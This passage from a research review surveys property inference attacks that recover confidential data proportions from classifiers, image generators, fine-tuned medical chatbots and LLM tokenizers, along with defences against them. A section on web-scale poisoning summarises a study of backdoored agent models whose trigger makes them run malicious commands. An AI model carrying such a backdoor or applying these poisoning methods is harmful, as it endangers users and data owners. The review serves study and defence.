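The attacker converts each probability into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the predicted probability. Across many records with the property, these values roughly follow a bell curve, which can be described by an average and a spread. Each shadow model provides many of these values but only one training example for a meta-classifier, so estimating the curve for each ratio takes only a few shadow models. The added records move the two curves apart and make them narrower. The attacker then checks which side of a threshold most of the target's values fall on.

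In one test on the census data, the attack distinguished a ratio of 1% from one of 3.5% with 96% accuracy after altering 0.4% of the training set. The added records equal about 40% of the genuine records with the property if the ratio is 1%, and about 11% if it is 3.5%. If people with the property almost never have the attacker's chosen label, a well-fitted model would give them that label with a probability of about 29% in the first case and 10% in the second, by this report's own calculation. It would predict the other label in both cases, so an attacker who saw only the predicted labels could not tell the two ratios apart.

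Chaudhari and colleagues also compared SNAP with the earlier attack on the share of women in the census data. With a logistic regression as the target and 3% of the data altered, SNAP was right 91% of the time and the earlier attack 57%. SNAP was also 56.5 times faster. Chase and colleagues had reported a much higher accuracy of 99% for the earlier attack on the same property, also at 3%. The two papers tested different pairs of ratios, but the ratios in each pair appear to be 20 points apart in both papers, so the choice of ratios probably does not explain the difference. The size of SNAP's advantage may therefore depend heavily on the setup.

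SNAP can also estimate a ratio without starting from two candidates. It starts at 50%, checks whether the target's probabilities suggest a higher or lower ratio, and repeats the check on the remaining half of the range. This took at most 12 shadow models to reach a precision of 0.1 percentage points. Chaudhari and colleagues estimate that the earlier methods need thousands of shadow models to reach a precision of 10 percentage points.

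The attack needs especially few added records to detect whether a rare property occurs in the data at all. For several properties, adding eight or fewer gave more than 95% accuracy. The tests covered groups such as people born in Germany, who made up either 0% or 0.10% of the training set, and people in protective services, who made up either 0% or 0.05%. If no genuine record has the property, the model can learn about it only from the attacker's records, so even a few have a strong effect.

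The argument that property inference exposes no one in particular is weaker for very rare properties, because inferring them comes close to attacking individuals. The dataset with the protective-services workers had 48,842 records, and the target's owner had at most half of them, so 0.05% of the owner's records covered at most about a dozen people. A more specific property could describe just one person.

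The targets were also larger than those of Chase and colleagues. The richer census dataset had 299,285 records, so the owner's half could have held up to about 150,000. One target was a smile detector built on ResNet-18 and trained on CelebA photographs. Chaudhari and colleagues report success rates above 90% across the four datasets with small shares of altered data.

### Tampering with the model or the code

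An attacker who can't add training records may still be able to supply the pretrained model that a victim trains further on private data. Tian studied attackers who alter this model in advance so that it processes examples with and without the property differently, which makes the property easier to detect in the finished model. The attacks reached AUC scores above 0.9 without much loss of accuracy on the main task. Such an attack could reveal whether the private data includes photographs of a certain person.

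This attack is a more direct challenge to the idea that central training is safe, because the victim's data are all genuine and no outsider takes part in the training. However, it only works if the victim chooses to start from the attacker's model.

An attacker can also influence training by supplying the training code. Chen and Pattabiraman, of the University of British Columbia, examined a malicious provider who does this but can only query the resulting model. Their attack was for membership inference, but code that runs on the private data could presumably also calculate a property ratio and hide it in the model.

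### From thousands of records to a billion documents

An attacker can supply a small percentage of a few thousand records much more easily than the same percentage of a web-sized training set. Research on backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, gives some idea of what attackers can achieve with smaller shares. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that can run commands on a user's computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data altered, the trigger made the largest model run a malicious command about 92% of the time. The attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005%.

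The table converts these shares into documents for a training set of a billion.

| Result | Share altered | Documents out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Property inference on census data and emails (Chase and colleagues) | about 10% | 100 million |
| Share of women in census data (Chaudhari and colleagues) | 3% | 30 million |
| 1% or 3.5% of census records (Chaudhari and colleagues) | 0.4% | 4 million |
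| Backdoor, about 92% success | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Backdoor, occasional success | 0.0005% | 5,000 |

Few attackers could get 4 million documents into a developer's training set, let alone 100 million. But inferring a rare property can take far fewer, because the added records have to be numerous only relative to the genuine records that have the property. If one document in 100,000 has it, a dataset of a billion documents contains 10,000 of them, and an attacker could match the 40% in the SNAP example by adding 4,000. Inferring a common property, such as the share of English text, would still require an enormous number of added documents.

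Backdoors can work with even fewer documents. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) puts the number of poisoned files needed to mislead a language model at fewer than 300. This number probably doesn't apply to estimating ratios, because a backdoor's trigger can be something that appears almost nowhere else, so few genuine documents contradict it. Testing whether a very rare property exists at all is more like a backdoor, and may be the most plausible form of this attack at web scale.

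No study seems to have tried property inference by poisoning on a large pretrained model. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* cites only the work of Chase's group and SNAP for property inference with poisoned data. The closest experiment on language models may be *Winter Soldier* (2026), in which Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues planted data in a pretraining set so that a dataset's owner could later tell whether a model had used it. Their method does not reveal what proportion of the training data has some property.

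The compute needed to train shadow models is another obstacle. Even with only four per ratio, as in SNAP, distinguishing two ratios would take eight pretraining runs. Smaller shadow models might work, but this is untested.

Fine-tuned models are a more realistic target. In a set of 50,000 patient–doctor dialogues, 0.4% is only 200. A few people posing as patients could write that many if the hospital trained on new conversations. The shadow models would also be feasible to train. But in all the attacks on fine-tuned language models that *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes, the attacker only observes, so it is still unknown whether a few hundred false dialogues would make such a model leak more.

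## 2021 to 2026: confidential properties of the data behind generative models

Attacks on generative models need no poisoning, because a faithful generator reproduces the proportions of its training data and the attacker only has to label and count its outputs. The count can be wrong if the generator has not learned the proportions or the attacker mislabels the outputs. Experiments since 2021 include clear examples of both errors.

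### Counting generated faces

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) carried out the first property inference attacks on generators in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these pictures from real ones. The attacker drew 20,000 samples from each trained generator, used a classifier to label each one (as a man or a woman, for example), and took the share with the property as an estimate of its share in the training data.

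The team trained 40 target models for each of five tasks, eight at each true ratio from 30% to 70%. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on three of these tasks.

| Generator's output | Property ratio | Training records | Accuracy of attacker's classifier | Error with random inputs | Error with chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | Men | 40,000 | over 95% | 2.4 | 9.8 |
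| Asian faces | People aged 18–20 | 10,800 | about 80% | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Census records | High incomes | 4,200 | over 86% | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 12 points, so the attack revealed a lot about the celebrities' sex and very little about the Asian faces' ages.

The last column is for an attacker who can choose the random numbers fed into the generator. This attacker trains 100 shadow GANs and searches for 100 inputs whose outputs best reflect each GAN's training ratio. The method helps mainly when the attacker can obtain fewer than about 150 pictures. With thousands, plain random sampling is more accurate and needs no shadow models.

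The weak age classifier explains part of the poor result on ages. If it labels 80% of faces correctly in both age groups and a share r of the faces are young, it will label a share 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) as young. When 70% of the faces are young, it will label 62% as young. Over the five ratios, this alone would produce an average error of 4.8 points, about half of the 9.7.

A second experiment separated the two sources of error more clearly. Zhou and colleagues used a ready-made gender classifier on GANs trained on Asian faces, which it often misjudged. When 30% of the training photographs showed men, it labelled 59% of the generated faces as male. But it also labelled 56% of the real training photographs as male, so the generator had reproduced its data fairly well and the classifier was at fault. An attacker with some labelled faces of the same kind could correct for this. If the classifier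 labels a share a of real men and a share b of real women as male, and a share m of the generated faces, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{m-b}{a-b}.$$

The inferred ratio can also help an attack on individuals. Zhou and colleagues trained a GAN on 2,048 photographs, 30% of them of men, and tried to tell which photographs had been in the training set. An existing membership attack had an AUC of 0.52, barely above chance. Raising the score of every woman's photograph and lowering that of every man's increased the AUC to 0.61. The gain comes entirely from the group a person belongs to, so it doesn't help the attack tell which women's photographs were in the training set.

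### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as image generators. They learn to remove increasing amounts of random noise from pictures, then create a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Hu and Pang (2023), in *PriSampler*, applied the counting attack to 20 diffusion models that produced face pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. They trained one model for each combination of four designs and five proportions of men in the training data, from 10% to 50%.

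| Design | Training photographs | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPSDE | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| DDPM | 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| SMLD | 50,000 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| VESDE | 50,000 | 3.9 | 6.8 |

The best constant guess, 30%, would be off by 12 points on average, so all four designs leaked the ratio. Each design was trained at only one size, so the apparent worsening of the estimate with more data could be due to differences in design. The errors for the two larger training sets are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that each estimate came from counting 500 pictures. With so few, chance alone would cause an average error of about 1.5 points.

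Hu and Pang tested the effect of image quality by attacking ten snapshots of one model taken during its training. The estimates became more accurate as the images improved, which is what one would expect if the generator were also learning the proportions in its training data.

Tables of records are easier to attack because each generated row includes the person's sex or age, so the attacker needs no classifier. Hu and Pang trained diffusion models on census, bank and patient records and estimated 12 property ratios, with errors between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points. In the bank's data, 30.2% of customers had a credit score below 600, and they estimated 29.4%. A competitor could use such a figure to judge how risky the bank's customers are.

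The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) repeats Hu and Pang's conclusion that diffusion models are "universally vulnerable" to property inference. But its passage on the subject relies only on their study, whose models were far smaller than commercial image generators.

### A web-scale image model

One later study, *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), did attack a generator trained on billions of pictures, but it tested only whether a property was present at all. The aim was to detect properties too rare to count, such as a particular person's face or a particular model of car. The attacker collects a few pictures with the property, which need not be in the training set, and generates about 10,000 pictures with the target model. Another network converts both sets of pictures into lists of numbers that are similar for similar subjects.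 If a few generated pictures are unusually close to the attacker's, the property was probably in the training data. Shadow models help set the threshold for closeness.

Results varied widely between datasets. The AUC was 0.95 to 0.97 for car models, but only 0.62 to 0.64 for 1,500 people in a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs. An attacker who wrongly flagged 1% of the absent people would have detected only about 3% of those present.

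For the categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.98. This was a fairly large test, since the 1,000-category version used here has about 1.3 million training pictures. However, some of these generators take the category as an input, which makes the category part of the task. In a test on bird species, the AUC was 0.95 for a generator that took the species as an input but only 0.68 for one that did not.

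Wang and colleagues also varied the training set from 5,000 to 30,000 celebrity photographs. The AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.64 for diffusion models and hardly changed for the other designs. They conclude that more data is not an effective defence, but the evidence is limited. The AUC had little room to fall, and the smaller sets were random selections from the larger one, so each person's share of the data stayed about the same on average. The experiment did not test what happens if a company adds a million photographs of other people, which would shrink each original person's share.

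The web-scale target was Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on LAION, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures. The property was an artist's style. Assuming that the model restores familiar styles better, the attacker hid a large square of a painting, had the model fill it in, and measured how closely the result matched the original. The attack achieved an AUC of 0.75.

Nobody had a complete list of the artists in LAION, so the team counted 100 artists as present because the model imitated them well when given their names. For absent styles, the team turned ordinary photographs into artificial oil paintings and sorted these into groups. The attack therefore had to distinguish real artists whom the model could already imitate from artificial styles, and it might well have succeeded even if it could not tell whether a given artist's work was in the data. Even if the result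 holds, it does not measure proportions, and none of these studies estimated a property ratio for a web-scale image model.

### A benchmark for language models

Huang and colleagues studied property inference in language models with PropInfer, the benchmark from which the hospital example was taken. They used ChatGPT to find 29,791 ChatDoctor dialogues that made the patient's sex clear, and checked 100 of its labels by hand without finding an error. They set aside 15,000 dialogues for the target models and kept the rest as the attacker's auxiliary data. They fine-tuned each target on 6,500 dialogues, of which 30%, 50% or 70% came from women. Three random selections per ratio gave nine targets for each combination of base model and training method.

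The base models were Llama-1, Llama-3 and Pythia, all with seven or eight billion parameters. Llama-1 and Pythia came out before ChatDoctor, so their pretraining data can't include its dialogues. Llama-3 came out later, so its pretraining data might include them.

Let x be the patient's message, y the doctor's answer and I a fixed instruction. One training method teaches the model to predict only the answer, by minimising

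$$-\sum_i \log f(y_i \mid I, x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

where f is the probability the model gives to the next word or part of a word. The other method joins I, x and y into one text and applies the same formula to all of it. This second kind of model could also help patients to compose their messages.

The generation attack uses the counting procedure from the hospital example, with openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question". For patients' sex, ChatGPT labels each text as female, male or unclear. The attacker discards the unclear texts, calculates the share of women for each of the three openings and averages the results. For Llama-3, the average error fell below two percentage points with as few as 500 texts.

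Discarding unclear texts is harmless in this experiment because all the training dialogues made the patient's sex clear, but a real hospital's dialogues would not all do so. If 80% of women's messages revealed their sex and only 50% of men's did, an attack on a model trained on equal numbers of messages from women and men would estimate that 62% of the patients were female.

The word-frequency attack uses the shadow-model method described at the start, and the hardest part is choosing the words. The attacker calculates how closely each word's frequency in the shadow models' texts is related to the share of women, and keeps the most closely related words.

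When Llama-1 was trained on whole dialogues, the words that best predicted the share of women were obvious. The frequency of "female" had a correlation of 0.96 with that share, and the frequency of "his" had a correlation of −0.96. When it was trained only on answers, the signal was weaker and less direct, and the best predictors included "ovaries" (0.78) and "scanty" (0.82). For Llama-3, they included "cigarette" and "quit", which became rarer as the share of women rose, perhaps because more of the men's dialogues dealt with smoking.

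### When the base model supplies the answer

The next table gives the errors in the estimated share of women, averaged over the three true ratios. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 percentage points.

| Base model | Whole dialogues: generation | Whole dialogues: word frequency | Answers only: generation | Answers only: word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
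| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

Prompting the two Llama models directly for the percentage of women produced errors of 13 to 16 points, no better than a constant guess. Prompting the fine-tuned Pythia produced no answer.

The generation attack fails on answer-only models because they were not trained to write like the hospital's patients. When an attacker prompts such a model to write as a patient, its output mostly reflects its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the three base models wrote as women 63% to 68% of the time.

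Llama-1 is the best example of this. When women wrote 30% of the training dialogues, the estimate was off by 36.5 points. A share can't be negative, so the estimate must have been too high, which means the model wrote as a woman about 66.5% of the time, compared with 64.2% before fine-tuning. When the true share was 70%, the error was only 1.5 points, but this looks like luck, because 70% is close to the model's share before fine-tuning. Pythia fits this pattern less well. When the true share was 30%, its estimate was about 77%, further from the truth than its 67.7% before fine-tuning, so training only on the answers can move the share of women among the generated patients away from the true one.

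About 64% of the labelled ChatDoctor dialogues come from women, almost the same as the base models' own rate. If Huang and colleagues had tested the attack only at that natural ratio, it would have seemed accurate even against models that revealed nothing about the data. They exposed the problem by using three different ratios.

The answer-only models also come closest to De Cristofaro's condition that the property be unrelated to the task. They learn only to answer a patient's message, whereas models trained on whole dialogues must also learn how patients write, so the mix of patients is part of what those models are meant to learn. The word-frequency attack still had errors of under 9 points on both Llama models. Sex is relevant to medical advice, though, and doctors' answers to women and men differ. Huang and colleagues suggest that many confidential properties are less relevant to the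 task, such as the incomes of customers who ask a company's chatbot for help, but they did not test any of these.

The word-frequency attack also depends on the base model. When the shadow models were built from the wrong base model, the attack's error on answer-only targets was about 20 percentage points at true ratios of 30% and 70%. Always guessing 50% would give the same error, so the attack's estimates may have carried no useful information. The mismatch hardly mattered for targets trained on whole dialogues, probably because fine-tuning had replaced most of the base model's behavior.

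### Three diagnoses, one true ratio each

For medical conditions, Huang and colleagues used only the generation attack. They also ran it on each model before fine-tuning. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Condition and true share | Base model | Before fine-tuning | Answers only | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders, 5.1% | Llama-1 | 3.45 | 2.55 | 1.76 |
| | Pythia | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.88 |
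| | Llama-3 | 3.45 | 1.43 | 0.63 |
| Digestive disorders, 12.7% | Llama-1 | 4.19 | 3.94 | 1.44 |
| | Pythia | 9.57 | 3.71 | 1.84 |
| | Llama-3 | 4.64 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Childbirth, 10.6% | Llama-1 | 9.88 | 7.95 | 6.99 |
| | Pythia | 9.85 | 7.63 | 6.23 |
| | Llama-3 | 10.32 | 7.73 | 4.59 |

On Pythia, the error for mental disorders is below two points, but it was just as low for the original model, which had never seen the dialogues. The drop from 9.57 to 1.84 points for digestive disorders is much better evidence that the model learned something from its data.

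Huang and colleagues write that their attack consistently beats the alternatives, but there is an exception. When they simply asked the fine-tuned Llama-1 what percentage of patients had digestive disorders, its answer was within 0.2 points of the truth, closer than any result in the table. All three copies gave the same answer. The model may have learned the figure, but it is more likely that it gave a plausible number that happened to be right. (One in eight, or 12.5%, would fit.)

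The experiment can't settle this because the true share never varied. For each base model and training method, there were only three target models, all trained on the same 50,000 dialogues. A fixed guess can therefore look as accurate as a real estimate. Repeating the test with digestive disorders at 5% and 25% of the data would show whether the estimates change with the true share.

The estimates for childbirth, a category that included pregnancy and infertility, were still off by 4.6 to 8 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training made the base models less likely to write about such topics. This could apply to Llama-3, but Llama-1 and Pythia had not even been trained to follow instructions, and they too almost never wrote about childbirth before fine-tuning. The three openings could also explain the error. They sample only dialogues that begin in a certain way, so if patients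 who ask about pregnancy usually begin differently, the attack will miss them even if the model reproduces its training data faithfully. Testing more varied openings, ideally taken from real messages, would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Hiding the ratio without retraining

Resampling the training data, which worked fairly well for classifiers, is a natural defence for generators too, but it requires retraining the model. Several researchers have therefore tried to change a trained model's outputs instead.

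Hu and Pang did this for diffusion models with PriSampler. The owner generates many faces, keeps a partly denoised version of each, and has a classifier label the finished faces by sex. A linear classifier then learns the boundary between the partly denoised versions that became men and those that became women. When generating new pictures, the owner pushes equal numbers of partly denoised versions to each side of the boundary and lets the model finish them. The output is about half male, whatever the ratio in the training data. However, anyone who has the weights can presumably avoid the defence by generating pictures without this step.

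For language models, Huang and colleagues tried changing the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model prefers likely words. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a patient's sex depended on a single word, with probability r of "female", the output share would be

$$\frac{r^{1/T}}{r^{1/T}+(1-r)^{1/T}}.$$

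For r = 30%, this formula gives 16% at T = 0.5 and 36% at T = 1.5, roughly matching the 20% and 42% measured for Llama-3. The defence only distorts the ratio. At T = 0.5, models trained on data with 30%, 50% and 70% women produced 20%, 45% and 87% women. An attacker who knew the temperature could easily convert these shares back to the training ratios.

The same four researchers proposed a stronger defence in June 2026. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* describes two versions of it. Both adapt preference training, which developers normally use to make chatbots more helpful or less offensive. The owner picks a public target ratio, such as 50% women, and trains the finished model until its output matches that ratio.

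In the first, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model generates texts from the attacker's openings. If too few are about women, the owner pairs texts about women with texts about men and trains the model to prefer those about women. If too many are, the owner reverses the preference. Between 50 and 500 examples are enough.

In the second, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the owner measures the current share r̂ in a fresh batch of texts and rewards each text o according to whether it would bring the share closer to the target r_t:

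$$R(o)=\begin{cases}P(o) & \hat r<r_t-\varepsilon\\ 1-P(o) & \hat r>r_t+\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

P(o) is 1 if the text o is about a woman and 0 if it is about a man. Training continues, with a new batch at each step, until the share of texts about women is within ε of the target. For the ChatDoctor models, ε was three percentage points. DPO took under half an hour on two GPUs, and GRPO took two to five hours on four.

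The main test used Llama-1, trained on whole dialogues with the same three ratios of women as before. The answer quality score measures how closely the model's replies resemble those of real doctors.

| Defence | Error of generation attack | Error of word-frequency attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Resampling and retraining | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| Temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
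| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Both versions defeat the generation attack, as expected, since they train against it directly. The word-frequency attack still does much better than a constant guess. Resampling stops both attacks.

DPO's error of 17.4 points was higher than for a constant guess, which suggests that the training overshot, so that models trained mostly on men's dialogues ended up writing slightly more often as women, and the reverse. The frequency of "his" supports this. On openings not used in the defence, its correlation with the share of women was −0.93 without a defence and +0.54 after DPO. The higher error doesn't mean better protection, because an attacker who expected the reversal could use it.

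The loss of usefulness appears small, but the ChatDoctor score is weak evidence of this, because Llama-1 scores 0.846 without the ChatDoctor fine-tuning, slightly higher than with it. MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, is a more informative test. On these calculations, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba, from 17% to 37.4%. DPO and GRPO reduced it to 36.8% and 37.0%, resampling to 34.9%, and a changed temperature to 30.9%.

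MedCalc-Bench is a poor test of secrecy, though, because there was little leakage to prevent. The property was the share of problems that used a certain formula for kidney function, which was 3%, 5% or 7%. Always guessing 5% gives an average error of 1.3 percentage points, while the attacks on undefended models trained on the whole text had an average error of about 1.0 points.

The defence can also make the attack more accurate if the owner chooses a target close to the true share. In a further test, the owner steered both digestive and mental disorders towards 5% of the output. This hid the true share of digestive disorders, which was 12.7%. But the true share of mental disorders was 5.1%, so the defence reduced the attack's error on it from 2.9 percentage points to 0.6 with DPO and 1.3 with GRPO. An attacker would not know which of the two estimates to believe.

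### Attackers who adapt

The defence trains on three known openings, so an attacker can respond by using others. The researchers tried four others. The generation attack's average error was 4.2 points without a defence, 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO, all better than a constant guess. The defence was weakest when the opening least resembled the ones in training. When the opening asked the model to imagine someone explaining their health concerns to ChatDoctor, GRPO raised the error only from 2.6 points to 4.6. The owner has to anticipate such openings, and an attacker can try many of them with almost no effort.

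Some words also stayed correlated with the training ratio. On the new openings, the correlation between "her" and the share of women remained above 0.9 under both versions. In *QuanText*, Wang and colleagues see this as a general weakness of defences that change only the secret share, because correlated attributes can still reveal it. For example, a hospital that hides how many of its patients have diabetes may still reveal this through the patients' ages.

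Their alternative is to rewrite the texts before anyone trains on them. The owner lists the attributes that matter, such as diagnosis and age group, and uses public data to prepare a set of possible mixtures of all of them. The method picks at random among the mixtures closest to the real one, and a language model rewrites each text to fit the chosen mixture. Under ideal conditions, this limits how much any attacker can gain. If the leakage is at most η, someone who could guess the secret with probability α beforehand can guess it with probability at most αe^η afterwards. For α = 20% and η = 0.1, that is about 22%. A model trained on the rewritten texts would have the same guarantee. However, a hospital might hesitate to train a medical assistant on altered cases.

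Two stronger attackers remain untested against preference training, including one that knows about the defence and puts its shadow models through the same process. The attacker in the published test only fine-tunes its shadow models. This difference may matter, because noise seemed to protect the census classifiers of 2022 until the attacker trained shadow models with the same noise.

The other attacker has the weights. Preference training changes the output of a model that has already learned from the confidential data, but it isn't designed to remove what the model learned. An attacker could look for remaining traces in the weights, or fine-tune the model a little further in the hope of undoing the defence. The researchers tested the defence only against the generation and word-frequency attacks, because no others had yet proved effective against language models, and left future attacks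 for later work. A hospital that can limit attackers to queries by keeping its model behind a web page would therefore have no evidence that the defence would still hold if it published the weights.

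## 2024 to 2026: estimating the data mixture of large language models

Few organisations could afford to pretrain dozens of shadow copies of a large language model, so researchers have looked for attacks that do not require them. These attacks usually target the data mixture, meaning the shares of different languages, sources or domains (such as web pages, books and computer code) in the pretraining data. The mixture strongly affects what a model does well, and many developers keep theirs secret. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers choose mixtures, lists recovering the mixture from a finished model as a direction for future research.

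These studies come closer to the scale of real AI systems than any other work on property inference. They cover models with up to 65 billion parameters, as well as files that OpenAI, Meta and other companies have released with their products.

### What the order of merges reveals

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, and most developers build theirs with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with a large sample of text split into single bytes (roughly, single letters). It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges that pair into a new token everywhere, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The result is an ordered list of merges.

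Many companies publish their tokenizer's list of merges even if they keep the model private, because customers need it to estimate what a query will cost. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that the order of the merges depends closely on the data mixture. The first pair merged must have been the most frequent pair in the whole sample, which is possible only for some mixtures.

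This example uses invented counts. Suppose a company trained a tokenizer on English and Spanish text, with an unknown share α of English. The attacker has ordinary texts in both languages and counts how often four letter pairs occur in each language.

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 0 |
| d + e | 5 | 25 |
| i + n | 20 | 5 |
| e + s | 12 | 14 |

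The published list begins with "th", "de" and "in", in that order. For simplicity, we assume that these are the only pairs and that a merge doesn't change the counts of the other pairs.

1. "th" came first, so it was at least as frequent as "de". This means 30α ≥ 5α + 25(1 − α), so α is at least 50%.
2. "de" came before "in", so 5α + 25(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 5(1 − α), and α is at most 57.1%.
3. "in" came before "es", so 20α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 12α + 14(1 − α), and α is at least 52.9%.

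Three merges narrow the English share to between 52.9% and 57.1%. A real merge list has tens of thousands of entries, and each merged pair had to be more common than every other pair available at that step.

The attacker's texts are only samples, so some of the inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and look for the mixture that needs the fewest. Let α_i be the share of category i, and let c be the number of times a pair occurs in the attacker's sample of that category after the earlier merges. If m is the pair merged at step t, then for every other pair p they require

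$$v^{(t)} + v_p + \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p}.$$

The terms v⁽ᵗ⁾ and v_p are the allowed violations and can't be negative. A standard optimisation program finds the shares that minimise the sum of the violations. This takes minutes in easy cases and up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

To test the attack, the team trained 100 tokenizers in each setting, each on 10 gigabytes of text mixed in random, known proportions. The table shows their results converted into typical errors in percentage points. The simpler methods ignore the order of the merges. They measure how efficiently the tokenizer encodes each category of text, or count the tokens typical of that category.

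| Categories in the mixture | Merge-order attack | Better of two simpler methods | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 0.02 | 9 | 20 |
| 112 natural languages | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 | 5 | 20 |
| 30 programming languages | 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 kinds of English text | 1.3 | 14 | 20 |

These are the most precise estimates in the literature on property inference. Languages are the easiest to tell apart because their vocabularies differ. English books and English web pages share most of their words, so their pair counts differ much less.

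The texts used for counting came from the same collection as the tokenizer's training data, which gave the attacker an important advantage. When the team instead counted pairs in Wikipedia to attack tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7, still far below the 12 points expected from a random guess.

### Tokenizers from OpenAI, Meta and others

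Hayase and colleagues then applied the attack to tokenizers that companies had released. They estimated that 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. Of these languages, French had the largest share, at 2.9%, and 68 had at least 0.1% each. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, they estimated that 63% of the data was computer code.

Nobody outside these companies can check the estimates directly, but several match what the developers have disclosed. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training data to keep only English, and the attack estimated that 99% of the data used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was English. For the first tokenizer from the French company Mistral, the five languages with the largest estimated shares are the five that Mistral lists as supported.

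All these figures describe the data used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. Meta reported that about 82% of the first LLaMA model's training data came from web crawls and 4.5% from books. The attack on the model's tokenizer gives 11% English web text and 23% books. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer on a separate mixture with more books. Alternatively, the attack may overestimate books. It finds them in every tokenizer, including 15% for GPT-2, whose makers did not deliberately include any. Kinds of English text are hard to separate even under ideal conditions, so the estimates for books are less reliable than those for languages.

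Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they reflect OpenAI's data. Only the 27,744 merges that Meta added reflect its own choices, and the attack attributes almost half of the data behind those merges to languages other than English.

The tokenizer's training data may be more closely connected to the pretraining data for OpenAI's models. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI has stated that it trained its tokenizers on the models' pretraining data. The paper's example is "davidjl", a token in OpenAI's vocabulary that is part of a Reddit user's name.

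A token's position in the list can also suggest how common a much narrower topic was in the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the roughly 1,600 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that have more than two Chinese characters. They classed almost half as polluted, mostly by pornography or online gambling. They then trained tokenizers on open collections of text to see how a token's position relates to its frequency. They used the position of one adult performer's name to estimate that pages related to that performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. This estimate is speculative because the relation between position and frequency is loose and the true figure is unknown.

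Merge order is less useful for detecting whether a developer used a particular dataset. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* that the best evidence for this is the presence of rare tokens, such as an unusual name that only that dataset repeats often enough for it to enter the vocabulary.

A developer could try to hide the data mixture by shuffling the tokenizer's merges, but Hayase and colleagues point out that most reorderings would make the tokenizer split words in unfamiliar ways. Keeping the merge list private is simpler, and Anthropic did so with Claude 3. Training the tokenizer on a different mixture from the model's would also work, although the tokenizer might then encode the model's data less efficiently.

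### Classifying what a model writes

Alternatively, the attacker can study the model's output. As with patients' diagnoses in a fine-tuned chatbot, the attacker generates many texts, labels them and counts the labels. Here the labels are broad sources, and the prompt should be as neutral as possible so that it doesn't steer the topic.

In *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the data mixture of MAP-NEO, an open model with seven billion parameters and a published mixture. They generated 100,000 texts from only the marker that begins a document, then used a fine-tuned Llama-3 to sort them into categories. The estimates were about right for web pages and code, which made up much of the data, but wrong for the other categories. Many of the generated texts were jumbles of web formatting that would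 be hard for anyone to classify.

The paper also proposes a formula for converting the shares of generated text into training shares, but the experiment did not use it because the necessary constants were unknown. The derivation is also flawed because it treats the average probability of a single sentence from a domain as the probability of the whole domain, which ignores how many different sentences the domain contains.

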